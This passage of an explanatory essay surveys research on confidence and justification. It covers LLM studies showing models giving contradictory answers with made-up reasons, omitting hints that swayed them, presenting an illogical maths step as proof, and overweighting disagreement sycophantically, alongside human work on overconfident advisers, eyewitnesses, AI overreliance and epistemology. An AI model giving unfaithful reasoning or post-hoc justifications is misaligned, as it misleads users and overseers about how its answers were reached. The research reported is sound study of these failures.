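Gemma gave contrary advice too much weight, unlike the agents in Rollwage and Fleming's simulation of confirmation bias, which gave contrary evidence too little. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, it gave agreeing advice roughly the right weight. When it could, its confidence was usually too close to 100% for the researchers to tell whether it did the same. They suggest that post-training may make models sycophantic. That could explain why Gemma overreacted to disagreement, but not why seeing its first answer made it less likely to change it.

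### Giving the same answer to opposite questions

A model may also write reasons for an answer it would have given anyway. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* by asking models whether one thing was larger, later or further south than another, and then asking again with the two swapped. If the answer to one question is yes, the answer to the other must be no. They wrote 4,834 such pairs and had 15 models reason step by step about each question ten times.

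In one pair of questions, researchers asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. When the researchers swapped the places, it argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents, and incorrectly answered no again. Over 200 trials of each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

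Models give contradictory answers by chance too, so the researchers counted a pair only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to that type of question leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
- That lean favoured the wrong answer on the question it got wrong more often.

By this standard, the share of contradictory pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning (two pairs) to 13.49% for GPT-4o mini. It was 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, so models trained to reason at length can score very well on this test. But Claude's rate rose slightly when the researchers raised its reasoning limit from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens. On some questions, the model declined to answer for lack of information when its reasoning was shorter, but made up grounds for an answer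 when its reasoning was longer.

A model could produce these contradictions without settling on an answer first. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that changing a question's wording may change which facts a model recalls. If it recalls a film's release date as 1994 in one version and 1997 in the other, it could base each answer on the date it recalled and still contradict itself. They reply that models sometimes keep their facts the same for one version of a question and change them for the other, but selective recall could produce that pattern too.

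The river example is harder to explain by recall, because Gemini correctly located both places each time and changed only its standard for comparing them. Arcuschin and colleagues also found that a model's internal activity before it started reasoning partly revealed whether it leaned towards yes or no. Both explanations may be right for different pairs.

In one study, a language model sometimes reached the correct answer to a hard maths problem through an illogical step and presented the result as if it had proved it. When the researchers asked about that step separately, the same model classified it as illogical.

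### Hints that the reasons leave out

Researchers have to infer what produced the answers to the pairs of questions, but they can be more certain of the cause if they supply it themselves. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint favouring one option. Some hints said that an expert recommended the option. Others presented it as the model's own earlier answer or put it inside a tag that labelled it as correct.

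If a model chose B without a hint and C with a hint favouring C, the hint had presumably changed its answer. Yet in its written reasoning, the model often argued for C on the merits and never mentioned the hint. Hints presented as the model's own earlier answer were the most effective, which fits the results from Gemma. Models followed hints least often on algebra problems and more often on common-sense questions, where it's easier to make a case for several options.

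Mirtaheri and Belkin then tested whether they could predict these shifts before the model had written any reasoning. They trained a probe on the model's internal activity just after it had read the question and hint, using only cases where the later reasoning didn't mention the hint. The probe's AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.82, where 0.5 is chance.

This is good evidence that something present before the reasoning affects the final answer, but it doesn't prove that the model had already decided. A model that is unsure of an answer is probably easier to influence, so the probe might be detecting uncertainty instead. Following the hint may also be sensible, since an expert's recommendation is evidence. In those cases, the problem is that the model's stated reasons leave out the evidence that changed its answer.

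Experiments that alter a model's internal activity give stronger evidence of early decisions. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that a simple probe could predict a model's final answer from its internal activity before the model began reasoning. Shifting that activity along the probe's direction changed the answer far more than equally large shifts in unrelated directions.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) similarly altered a model's activity along the direction for a decision, in this case whether to call an external tool such as a search engine. This reversed the choice in 7–79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. When the choice changed, the model's written reasoning often justified the new one. This is the clearest case of *rationalization* in this section, because the experimenters caused the change and the model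 gave other reasons for it.

The wide range suggests that early decisions are much easier to override in some settings than in others. Mirtaheri and Belkin also cite a study of multi-step arithmetic in which some models seemed to work out the answer gradually as they wrote. We therefore can't assume that a reasoning trace fully explains how a model reached its answer, or that the model wrote it to justify an answer it had already reached.

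### When a first leaning shapes the reasoning

A model may start out favouring one answer without having settled on it. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer questions without any reasoning and measured how heavily its token probabilities favoured one option. Each model then reasoned step by step and answered again.

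The most detailed results are for Mistral-7B on common-sense questions. When the model strongly favoured one option before reasoning, its reasoning was shorter, focused on that option and gave fewer reasons for rejecting the others. It also usually ended with the same answer, even when that answer was wrong.

We'd expect some of this pattern from a reasonable person, who needs less time for questions that seem easy. It could also arise without biased reasoning, because a model that has learned something false may rely on the same falsehood when it answers immediately and when it reasons step by step.

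Wan and colleagues think these leanings help explain why step-by-step reasoning is more useful in maths than in common-sense tasks. Reasoning raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on algebra problems from 21.7% to 34.3%, but lowered it on common-sense questions from 71.1% to 69.0%. The contrast was weaker in OLMo2-7B, another model they tested, which gained 28 percentage points on algebra and 14 on common-sense questions.

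*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) describes a simple question that exposes a strong first leaning: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away? They have to drive, because the car needs to be there. But Qwen3-8B, a small open model, recommended walking in 194 of 210 trials, typically with sensible points about short distances. It did barely better when allowed to reason at length.

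Jo then used a second model, trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, to look for the answer before Qwen wrote it. The second model answered "walk" in 15 of 22 trials (68%), compared with 17% of the time on unrelated texts. It also answered "walk" in five of the six trials in which Qwen went on to recommend driving, so longer reasoning may have overturned an early leaning. The samples are small, and the results depend heavily on how the question is asked. On text that already included the answer, the second model answered "walk" in 11 of 16 trials when asked to choose between walking and driving, but in only 2 of 16 when asked an open question.

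He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measure whether reasoning tends to reinforce whatever a model first thought. As discussed earlier, the usual theory of rational belief holds that people shouldn't be able to predict which way good reasoning will move them. The researchers therefore compared a model's confidence at the start and end of its reasoning over many questions, and fitted the equation

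change in confidence = *M* × starting confidence + constant.

If the usual theory is right, a rational reasoner's *M* should be about zero. If *M* is 0.2, a claim that starts at 80% gains, on average, 10 points more (or loses 10 points less) than one that starts at 30%, so the two end up further apart. A negative *M* would mean reasoning tends to bring them closer together.

He and colleagues tested models from several developers on forecasts of real events, disputed opinions from an online forum, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. *M* was generally positive. Random error in the starting figures can't explain this result, because it would push *M* down. But another language model estimated confidence from the text, so *M* could be positive partly because people often write arguments that start cautiously and end firmly.

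However, higher values of *M* were associated with less accurate forecasts, as measured by the Brier score, so the pattern is less likely to be only a matter of style. Dorst's defence of predictable changes in belief is also hard to apply here, because in his example the search that shifts people's beliefs also makes those beliefs more accurate.

### Is this motivated reasoning?

Mirtaheri and Belkin call a model's reasoning "motivated" whenever a hint changes the answer and the model then argues for the hinted option. This fits the broad definition given earlier. In Kunda's account, however, people's wishes direct their reasoning, and the results of these experiments can be explained without assuming that the model wants its answer to be true.

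Kumaran and colleagues attribute Gemma's stubbornness to a drive for self-consistency. A simpler possibility is that a model trained to predict human text learns to defend what it has just written, as people usually do. Arcuschin and colleagues' results fit this idea, though they don't test it directly. Llama 3.1 70B, which had only pre-training, contradicted itself on 3.25% of pairs, compared with 2.09% for the related assistant model Llama 3.3 70B, so rewards in post-training can't be the only cause.

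A model with a political identity might show something closer to human motivated reasoning. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2025) gave models traits such as a political affiliation or a gender, and found that these biased the models' answers much as motivated reasoning biases people's.

Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, used ten models with no assigned identity to repeat four studies in which researchers had tried to change people's motives. In one of the original studies, Americans read about a 2007 energy law, and those told they would later have to justify their party affiliation agreed with their party more than a control group did. Pate and colleagues gave the models the same texts and instructions, then compared the models' average answers in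 each condition with people's.

None of the models consistently resembled people. GPT-4o mini came closest in the energy study, with a rank correlation of 0.53 (1 would mean the conditions were in the same order), but its correlation in another study was −0.26. Models often declined to give an opinion, so the researchers could compare only three of the ten with people in all four studies.

This result is less surprising than it sounds, because a model with no party affiliation can't favour its party when told to justify that affiliation. The experiment shows only that these prompts don't produce the human pattern in models, not that models lack biases. Pate and colleagues also gave some models demographic identities matching the participants in one study, about fracking and carbon nanotubes, and still didn't reproduce the human results. This conflicts with what Dash and colleagues found,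 but the test was limited to those models and that study. Whether a persona produces the human pattern may depend on the topic and the assigned traits.

Even if a persona reliably produced the pattern, the model might only be imitating the kind of person described. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues had models answer as experts or laypeople, or as people of different races, genders and ages, and found that the models' stated confidence followed stereotypes. A model playing a Republican might likewise distrust an unwelcome study because it has learned that Republicans do so. It could then give the same reasons as a partisan without wanting the study to be wrong.

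The best evidence that wishes affect people's beliefs comes from experiments that randomly assign people a stake in the answer. The closest equivalent for a model is probably a reward during training. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) uses the term "motivated reasoning" for reasoning traces shaped by such rewards. A reward can teach a model to argue for a conclusion regardless of the evidence, but that doesn't show that the model wants the conclusion to be true.

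The cause also affects how easily the bias can be removed. Gemma stopped favoring its first answer when the researchers told it that the answer was someone else's. Telling a partisan the same about her opinion wouldn't remove her bias, because it comes from wishes that she carries from one question to the next.

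## How confidence persuades listeners who cannot check the evidence

A patient usually can't compare a diagnosis with the medical literature, and a juror didn't see the crime. But both can hear how sure the doctor or the witness sounds, and people often take a speaker's confidence as a sign of how much she knows. Psychologists call this shortcut the *confidence heuristic*.

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) had college students compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One was fairly well calibrated, while the other gave more extreme probabilities and was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They thought he knew more and, in the third experiment, that he had been right more often. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study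 finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), an early account of the research, both advisers were actually right about the same number of stocks, and two-thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one.

The heuristic is sensible when more confident speakers are right more often. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) cites several studies of advice in which this was true. But one person's confidence can track her accuracy while another's doesn't. In the earlier example, Cara was right every time she said 90%, and Ann, who always said 90%, was right only 70% of the time. A listener who hears only one answer from each can't tell whose confidence tracks her accuracy.

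Some listeners distrust extreme confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025) found in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation was very certain. In Price and Stone's third experiment, students who enjoy thinking hard were more drawn to the overconfident adviser, which suggested almost the opposite. Both results may be right, because enjoying hard thinking isn't the same as questioning a first impression.

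### When a confident speaker turns out to be wrong

An error can damage a confident speaker's credibility more than an unsure speaker's. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) found this in two experiments, reported in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* and described in Jarrett's (2007) *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In one, 48 students read a court transcript in which a key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted to being uncertain. In half the transcripts, the witness was wrong by an hour and a half about when a thief had left the victim's room. Students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when there was no mistake, but less credible when there was one.

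In the other experiment, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an unsure one. They believed the confident witness until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day. The participants then found the unsure witness more credible.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded from later experiments that people assume a speaker's confidence is a good sign of her accuracy until they get evidence about how well the two match. Using that evidence seems harder than noticing confidence or errors. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports that adults distrusted poorly calibrated speakers, but children aged five and six did not.

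Sah and colleagues tested whether the penalty depends on how easily listeners can find out about errors. They had 184 people, mostly students, guess the weights of people in photographs for a chance to win money. After each guess, a fictional adviser named a ten-pound range and said how sure he was, and participants could then revise their guess. Some advisers were 95% sure on average and others 30%. They were either right about all of the first five photographs or wrong about all of them, and participants learned the true weight each time. Participants later rated their adviser's credibility on a five-point scale:

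| | Adviser was right | Adviser was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% sure on average | 4.00 | 2.23 |
| 30% sure on average | 3.67 | 2.84 |

Participants had good reason to be harder on the confident advisers who were wrong. A well-calibrated adviser who is 30% sure each time will be wrong five times in a row about 17% of the time, while one who is 95% sure each time will do so about once in three million times.

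In a second experiment with 377 people, participants who got no feedback moved their guesses 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's figure but only 60% of the way towards an unsure adviser's, whether or not the advice was right. When feedback was free, the adviser's confidence made no significant difference to how far participants moved.

A third group could buy feedback with one of the lottery tickets they were playing for. Only 35% of those with a confident adviser ever did, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one. Checking less is reasonable when an adviser is probably right, but it also makes an overconfident adviser's errors more likely to go unnoticed.

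### Eyewitnesses at the lineup and in court

At a trial in 1985, Jennifer Thompson confidently identified Ronald Cotton as the man who had raped her. The jury convicted him largely because of her testimony, and he spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. But Thompson had been far less sure when the police first showed her photographs, as Wixted and Wells (2017) recount in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*. She hesitated for nearly five minutes, then said, "I think this is the guy." The police encouraged her choice, and she became increasingly certain.

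By the time Wixted and Wells wrote, DNA tests had overturned 349 wrongful convictions in the United States since 1989. Mistaken eyewitnesses had contributed to more than 70% of them.

Experiments confirm that feedback can inflate a witness's confidence. In *"Good, You Identified the Suspect"* (1998), Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield showed people a security video and asked them to pick out the gunman from photographs that didn't include him. Some of those who picked someone then heard the remark in the title. They later remembered being more certain when they chose than people who heard no remark did. Douglass and Steblay (2006) combined 20 tests of this effect and found that such remarks raised remembered certainty by about 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect.

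Many American courts have responded by telling jurors to give little weight to a witness's confidence. New Jersey's instructions call it "generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy". Wixted and Wells think this goes too far, because it treats a witness's confidence at the first lineup like her confidence at trial. They argue that confident identifications of a suspect are highly accurate under what they call pristine conditions:

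- The lineup has one suspect, and the other people in it, called fillers, are known to be innocent but look similar.
- The officer running it doesn't influence the witness.
- It is the first test of the witness's memory, and she says how sure she is immediately.

If a witness has low confidence when first identifying a suspect, the identification may well be wrong, however the police run the lineup. If Cotton's jurors had given more weight to Thompson's first statement, "I think this is the guy," than to her certainty in court, they might have acquitted him.

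The dispute is partly about statistics. In a 2014 court brief, the American Psychological Association cited research that put the average correlation between confidence and accuracy between just above 0 and 0.29, and an older analysis that put it at 0.41 for some kinds of identification. It also cited a study in which as many as 40% of the witnesses who picked someone were wrong despite saying they were 90–100% confident.

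Confidence can be useful even when its correlation with accuracy is low. Suppose half of all witnesses are 70% confident and half are 90% confident, and both groups are perfectly calibrated. The less confident witnesses are wrong three times as often, which a jury would want to know, but the correlation between confidence and accuracy is only 0.25.

The error rate among confident witnesses depends on which choices we count. Imagine 200 fair lineups of six people, with the culprit in half of them. When he is there, 30 of 100 witnesses confidently pick him and nobody confidently picks a filler. When he isn't, 6 of 100 confidently pick someone, and about one of those six picks the innocent suspect. If we count every confident choice, 6 of 36 are wrong, or 17%. If we count only choices of suspects, 1 of 31 is wrong, or 3%. The lower figure is more relevant to a defendant, because police know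 the fillers are innocent.

The lower figure can also mislead in the same example. If the culprit were in only 20 of the 200 lineups, witnesses would confidently pick about six guilty suspects and two innocent ones, so almost a quarter of the suspects they picked would be innocent. We can therefore use a study to judge how much to trust a confident witness only if we know how often the police put the right person in the lineup.

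In *Estimating the Reliability of Eyewitness Identifications from Police Lineups*, Wixted, Mickes and colleagues (2016) studied real witnesses in Houston and estimated that about 97% of confident identifications of suspects were right. They used a statistical model because nobody knew for certain which suspects were guilty.

In *Convicting with Confidence?*, Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues accept that a witness's confidence at the first lineup can be informative, but argue that supporters of this evidence overstate how much juries should rely on it. Wixted and Wells, citing Garrett's earlier research, write that witnesses in most DNA exoneration cases were unsure at first. Berkowitz and colleagues reply that such claims exaggerate what anyone knows about the witnesses' initial confidence. Both sides agree that a witness's confidence in court is poor evidence.

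### Convincing oneself in order to convince others

Thompson believed what she said, so jurors could not have caught her lying. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves partly because it makes their deception of others harder to detect. Someone who knows she is exaggerating may look nervous or contradict herself, and believing the exaggeration makes those signs less likely. If he is right, people may overrate themselves because it helps them persuade others, and not only because it feels good.

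In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) tested this theory in two experiments with 688 people. Participants took a difficult test. The researchers then told half of them they could earn money by convincing other people, face to face, that they had done well. Before these meetings, everyone privately reported how well they thought they had done. Those who expected to persuade someone were more overconfident.

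The researchers also gave participants partly random feedback, which made some more confident than others for reasons unrelated to their performance. The more confident participants were then more persuasive.

This is good evidence that expecting to persuade someone can inflate people's confidence in themselves. As in the experiments that randomly assigned people a role in a lawsuit, the two groups should have had the same abilities and prior beliefs on average. Participants reported their beliefs in private, so they weren't just bluffing. But the experiment can't show that self-deception evolved for this purpose, since people might learn from experience that believing in themselves helps.

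Overconfidence may also bring status. In *A Status-Enhancement Account of Overconfidence*, Anderson, Brion and colleagues (2012) report six studies. People who overrated their ability gained more status in their groups, apparently because they behaved in ways that made them look competent. People who wanted status more were also more overconfident.

Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013), in *When Overconfidence Is Revealed to Others*, found that groups still viewed overconfident members positively after learning their actual ability. This seems to conflict with what happened to the confident witnesses and advisers who were wrong. One possible reason for the difference is that a group member can be likeable or useful in other ways, while a witness or an adviser is useful only if she is right.

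### What people can tell from a language model's answer

People who ask a language model for advice often can't check its answer either. They see only its text, which post-training may have made sound too sure, and not the probabilities behind it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information people miss as a result. They used token probabilities to calculate the confidence of three models that developers have since replaced with stronger ones (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini). They then showed 122 people the models' answers and explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

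The models' own confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. The readers' confidence did so only slightly better than chance, at 0.59 to 0.60. Readers were also too sure of the answers to multiple-choice questions, which may partly reflect how the questions were chosen. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of them right, so a reader who expected it to do as well as usual would have looked overconfident. But the choice of questions can't explain why readers were so much worse than the models at telling which answers were wrong, since both saw the same questions.

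Steyvers and colleagues then had the models begin their explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and varied how long the explanations were. The confidence of the 179 participants closely followed the wording. Longer explanations also made them more confident in an answer, but no better at judging whether it was right (AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and how sure it was). The extra text seems to have had much the same effect as the extra pages of Joseph Kidd's case file, which made Oskamp's judges more confident but hardly more accurate.

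Participants rarely had better information than the model. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

People can also infer confidence from behaviour alone. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) had 113 people watch a person and a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a hidden pattern. The researchers generated both sets of choices in the same way, so the two were equally fast and accurate. Observers rated how confident each seemed, from 0 to 100. They gave higher ratings to faster choices, correct choices and, among correct choices, easier ones. They also rated the robot as more confident than the person, with averages of 54.2 and 45.7.

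The difference also appeared when the researchers described the machine as a computer algorithm, and when the task was to compare the populations of two countries. It was not significant when the task was to name the emotion on a face, perhaps because people don't expect machines to be good at that.

Colombatto and Fleming traced the difference to beliefs about ability. They showed participants two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. They then secretly made the two equally accurate, but participants still thought the one with the better record was more confident. So people assume that an adviser they think is accurate must be confident, as well as treating confidence as a sign of accuracy.

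People may interpret speed differently in a conversation. In an experiment described in NYU's *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better*, 240 people used a chatbot that replied after two, nine or twenty seconds. A short pause could make the same reply seem more thoughtful and useful. The experiment didn't measure how confident the chatbot seemed, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

### How AI advice changes people's confidence in their own answers

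*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested what happens when a model's advice is wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people were given six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

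In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the AI's advice appeared automatically. Among people who weren't paid for accuracy, those without AI declined 35% of the questions and those with it declined 1%. Across all the groups that weren't paid for accuracy, people got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it.

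Only the third experiment, with 812 people, measured confidence. Half the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for declining.

| | No AI, unpaid | AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Right answers | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Average confidence, 0–100 | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |

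Without AI, unpaid participants' average confidence was close to the share of questions they got right. With AI, their average confidence was 66 points higher than the share they got right. Participants rated their confidence rather than estimating a probability, so this gap is only a rough measure of overconfidence, but it is too large to be explained by how they used the scale alone.

The advice must also have replaced some correct answers that participants knew or could have guessed. Out of every 100 questions, unpaid participants with AI declined to answer 16 fewer than those without it, but got 18 fewer right.

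Money made people more careful. They consulted the AI on an average of 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 when unpaid, and got more answers right. Even so, paid participants with AI lost about 6 cents per question, and those without it lost about 1 cent. Both groups would have done better to decline every question. The researchers had predicted that money would do less to encourage people to decline questions when AI was available, but none of the three experiments that tested this supported it.

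Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the AI can't have been sensible delegation because its advice was usually wrong, but participants didn't know that. Someone whose chatbot is usually right about films may be reasonable to trust it on this question too, even if its answer is false. The unpaid participants also had nothing to lose by copying an answer they doubted, though this doesn't explain their high confidence.

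The paper has not been peer reviewed, according to IBM's news site, IBM Think. It also does not measure how often AI advice is right in ordinary use. The researchers chose both the questions and the model to produce errors, and newer models often got all but the hardest question right. However, Marcoccia and colleagues cite supporting evidence from experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), who secretly varied the accuracy of an AI's advice. People who consulted the AI when its advice was wrong became less accurate but more confident.

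It is less clear that people trust AI more than they would trust a person. Marcoccia and colleagues contrast their results with research in which people typically moved about a third of the way towards someone else's advice. But Sah and colleagues' participants moved 93% of the way towards a confident person's advice when they couldn't check his record. They had reason to trust him because they believed he had seen a better photograph. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test how participants responded to the same wrong answers from a person, so their experiments can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of any confident adviser.

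Colombatto and Fleming made such a comparison using the hidden-pattern task. Their 52 participants were more willing to change their answer when an algorithm disagreed with them than when an equally accurate person did. This suggests that people defer more to machines on some tasks, but these advisers only answered "left" or "right", without the fluent explanation that a chatbot adds.

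## Whether confidence can stand in for justification

A confident adviser can persuade people who have no way of checking what he tells them. Whether his confidence is a good reason to believe him, or for him to believe himself, is a question about justification. Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- Being sure of something makes the belief justified.
- Being sure of something is some evidence that it is true.
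- People treat being sure as if it were evidence.

There is strong evidence that people find a statement truer when it is easy to read or comes with an unrelated insight, and that they tend to trust advisers who sound sure. But experiments on their behaviour can't establish whether they are right to do so.

If being certain were enough to justify a belief, Fred, who is certain that all vaccines are dangerous, would be justified in believing it, which is absurd. The philosophers who come closest to saying that certainty is enough defend a narrower claim.

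### Descartes and clear perception

In *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), René Descartes looked for a belief he couldn't doubt. He reasoned that even if a powerful demon were deceiving him about everything else, he would have to exist to be deceived. When he asked what made him certain of this, he found only that he perceived it very clearly and distinctly. He concluded that whatever he perceived in this way was true.

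Descartes explained clear and distinct perception in *Principles of Philosophy* (1644). A perception is clear if it is present and open to an attentive mind, and distinct if it also contains nothing unclear. Someone with a toothache perceives her pain clearly. But if she assumes that something in the tooth resembles the pain, her perception isn't distinct, because she has mixed it with a judgment she hasn't examined.

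Descartes didn't think that every feeling of certainty justified a belief. He admitted that he had once been sure of things he later doubted, and explained that he had believed them out of habit and only thought he perceived them clearly. This explanation protects his rule from counterexamples, but makes the rule harder to apply. Pierre Gassendi objected that everyone thinks they clearly perceive the truth they defend, and that people have died for opposing opinions. Descartes replied that nobody could prove that such people really perceived their opinions clearly and distinctly. But if real and apparent clarity can feel the same, a person can't tell which one she has from how certain she feels.

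Descartes wanted a guarantee that clear perception is never mistaken, and he found it in a God who doesn't deceive. Antoine Arnauld pointed out that this looks circular, because Descartes seems to rely on clear perception to prove that God exists.

### When a claim seems true

The philosopher Michael Huemer defends a more modest principle called phenomenal conservatism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism*, the principle is that if a claim seems true to you, that gives you at least some justification for believing it, unless you have a *defeater*, or reason for doubt. If a wall looks red to you, you have some justification for believing it is red. If you then learn that a red lamp is shining on it, you lose that justification.

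The principle covers memories and intellectual impressions as well as perception. In *Seemings and Justification*, Chudnoff compares it with a narrower view, defended by Jim Pryor, that covers only perceptual experience.

A seeming differs from confidence. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines seem unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after you have measured them and are sure they are equal. You can also be sure of something that doesn't seem true, such as a result in probability that you have proved but still find counterintuitive. Phenomenal conservatism therefore doesn't imply that confidence justifies a belief. At most, it implies that confident beliefs have some justification when they also seem true.

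Huemer's best-known argument is that people who reject the principle undermine their own position. They reject it because their objections seem right to them, so if seemings provide no justification, their rejection has none either. One answer is that a belief can begin with a seeming but be justified by something else, such as the reliability of the person's reasoning.

The principle also appears to justify too much. *Michael Huemer, Skepticism and the Veil of Perception*, a set of comments on Huemer's 2001 book, takes the example of David Lewis, a philosopher who believed that other possible worlds are as real and concrete as ours. If this seemed true to Lewis and he had no defeaters, he could have answered a sceptic just by citing Huemer's principle. Huemer could reply that "some justification" may be very little and that other people's disbelief may be a defeater. But the less justification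 a seeming gives, the less useful the principle is against sceptics. *Phenomenal conservatism and the problem of reflective awareness* (2018) argues that the principle could make sense of everyday reasoning but doesn't answer sceptics effectively.

Many supporters of the principle also hold that seemings are evidence. Jackson, in *Against the Phenomenal View of Evidence*, objects to this because of what it implies about disagreement. Suppose two jurors hear the same testimony, and the defendant seems guilty to one and innocent to the other. We would normally say they disagree about the same evidence. But if seemings are evidence, each juror has evidence the other lacks, and people who disagree would hardly ever have exactly the same evidence.

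### Jill and the angry face

Susanna Siegel's *Cognitive Penetrability and Perceptual Justification* (2012) raises a different problem. In Siegel's example, Jill believes, without good reason, that Jack is angry with her. When she sees him, her belief makes his neutral face look angry, and she takes this as confirmation. By Huemer's principle, she now has some justification she lacked before, although she has learned nothing about Jack's mood. Siegel compares this to gossip. If Jill tells Jack a rumour, and he forgets where he heard it and repeats it to her, she shouldn't count his report as further support.

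Huemer's kind of reply is that we should judge Jill by what she can tell from her own point of view. To her, seeing Jack is just like seeing someone who really is angry, and she doesn't know that her belief has affected what she sees. It would be odd for her to conclude that his face is neutral when it looks angry. On this view, her mistake was to form the original belief without good reason, and it was reasonable to trust her eyes afterwards.

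The disagreement is partly about which probabilities matter. Suppose that angry faces normally look angry to Jill 90% of the time, and neutral faces 10% of the time. If Jack looks angry to her, the odds that he is angry should then rise ninefold, which takes the probability from 50% to 90%. But today his face would look angry to her whatever his mood, so his looking angry shouldn't change the odds. Huemer's reply is persuasive about what we can expect of Jill, who doesn't know this, but less persuasive about whether her belief has any real support. Hanna (2011) similarly argues in *Against Phenomenal Conservatism* that the principle would let beliefs justify themselves in cases where they plainly shouldn't.

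### When being sure is a good guide

Reliabilists avoid this result. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Seeing what one expects to see isn't such a process, so Jill's impression doesn't justify her belief. On this view, feeling certain supports a belief only where beliefs that feel certain are usually true.

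Felt certainty is evidence only if people feel it more often when they are right than when they are wrong. They don't have to be well calibrated. In the earlier example, Cara's 90% was good evidence that an answer was right, but Ann's wasn't, because she gave 90% for every answer.

Whether confidence is evidence that someone is right depends on the person and the subject. A weather forecaster's confidence is a good guide to whether it will rain, but a police officer's growing confidence that he can spot liars may not be a good guide to who is lying. Timing can also matter, since a witness's certainty at trial is weaker evidence than her certainty at a well-run first lineup.

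Reliabilism has difficulties too. Laurence BonJour (1980) imagined Norman, who is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant but has no reason to think so. One day he finds himself believing that the president is in New York. His belief comes from a reliable process, yet it seems unreasonable for him to trust it. In the opposite case, a deceiving demon gives someone experiences exactly like ours. Nearly all her beliefs are false, but she seems as reasonable as we are.

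It is also unclear how to describe the process that leads to a belief. "Trusting a belief when I feel sure" may be fairly reliable, while "trusting a belief when I feel sure because I've read it five times" is not, and the same belief can fit both descriptions. To know how much to trust her certainty, a person needs a record of how often she has been right in similar cases, and she has to decide which cases are similar.

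### Counting the same evidence twice

Even a reliable feeling of certainty isn't always additional evidence. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of having pneumonia. An X-ray then raises the odds to 4 to 1, so she is 80% confident. She knows she is usually right when she is this confident. If she treats her confidence as further evidence and multiplies the odds by four again, she reaches 16 to 1, or 94%. Doing it once more takes her above 98%, although she has still seen only one X-ray.

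Her mistake is to count the X-ray more than once. If *E* is her evidence, *C* is the confidence she reaches by weighing it, and *H* is the claim that the patient has pneumonia, then

probability of *H* given *E* and *C* = probability of *H* given *E*.

Once she has taken *E* into account, *C* adds nothing, so counting *C* as further evidence would be a mistake. Google's Gemma model made a similar mistake when it became more confident in its first answer just from seeing it again.

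A colleague who hasn't seen the X-ray can use the doctor's confidence as evidence. If he also starts at even odds and knows that she is well calibrated, he should move to 80% when she says she is 80% confident. If he has independent evidence of the same strength, such as a blood test, he can multiply the odds and reach 94%. But if he has read the same X-ray and is already 80% confident himself, her agreement adds little beyond some reassurance that neither of them misread it.

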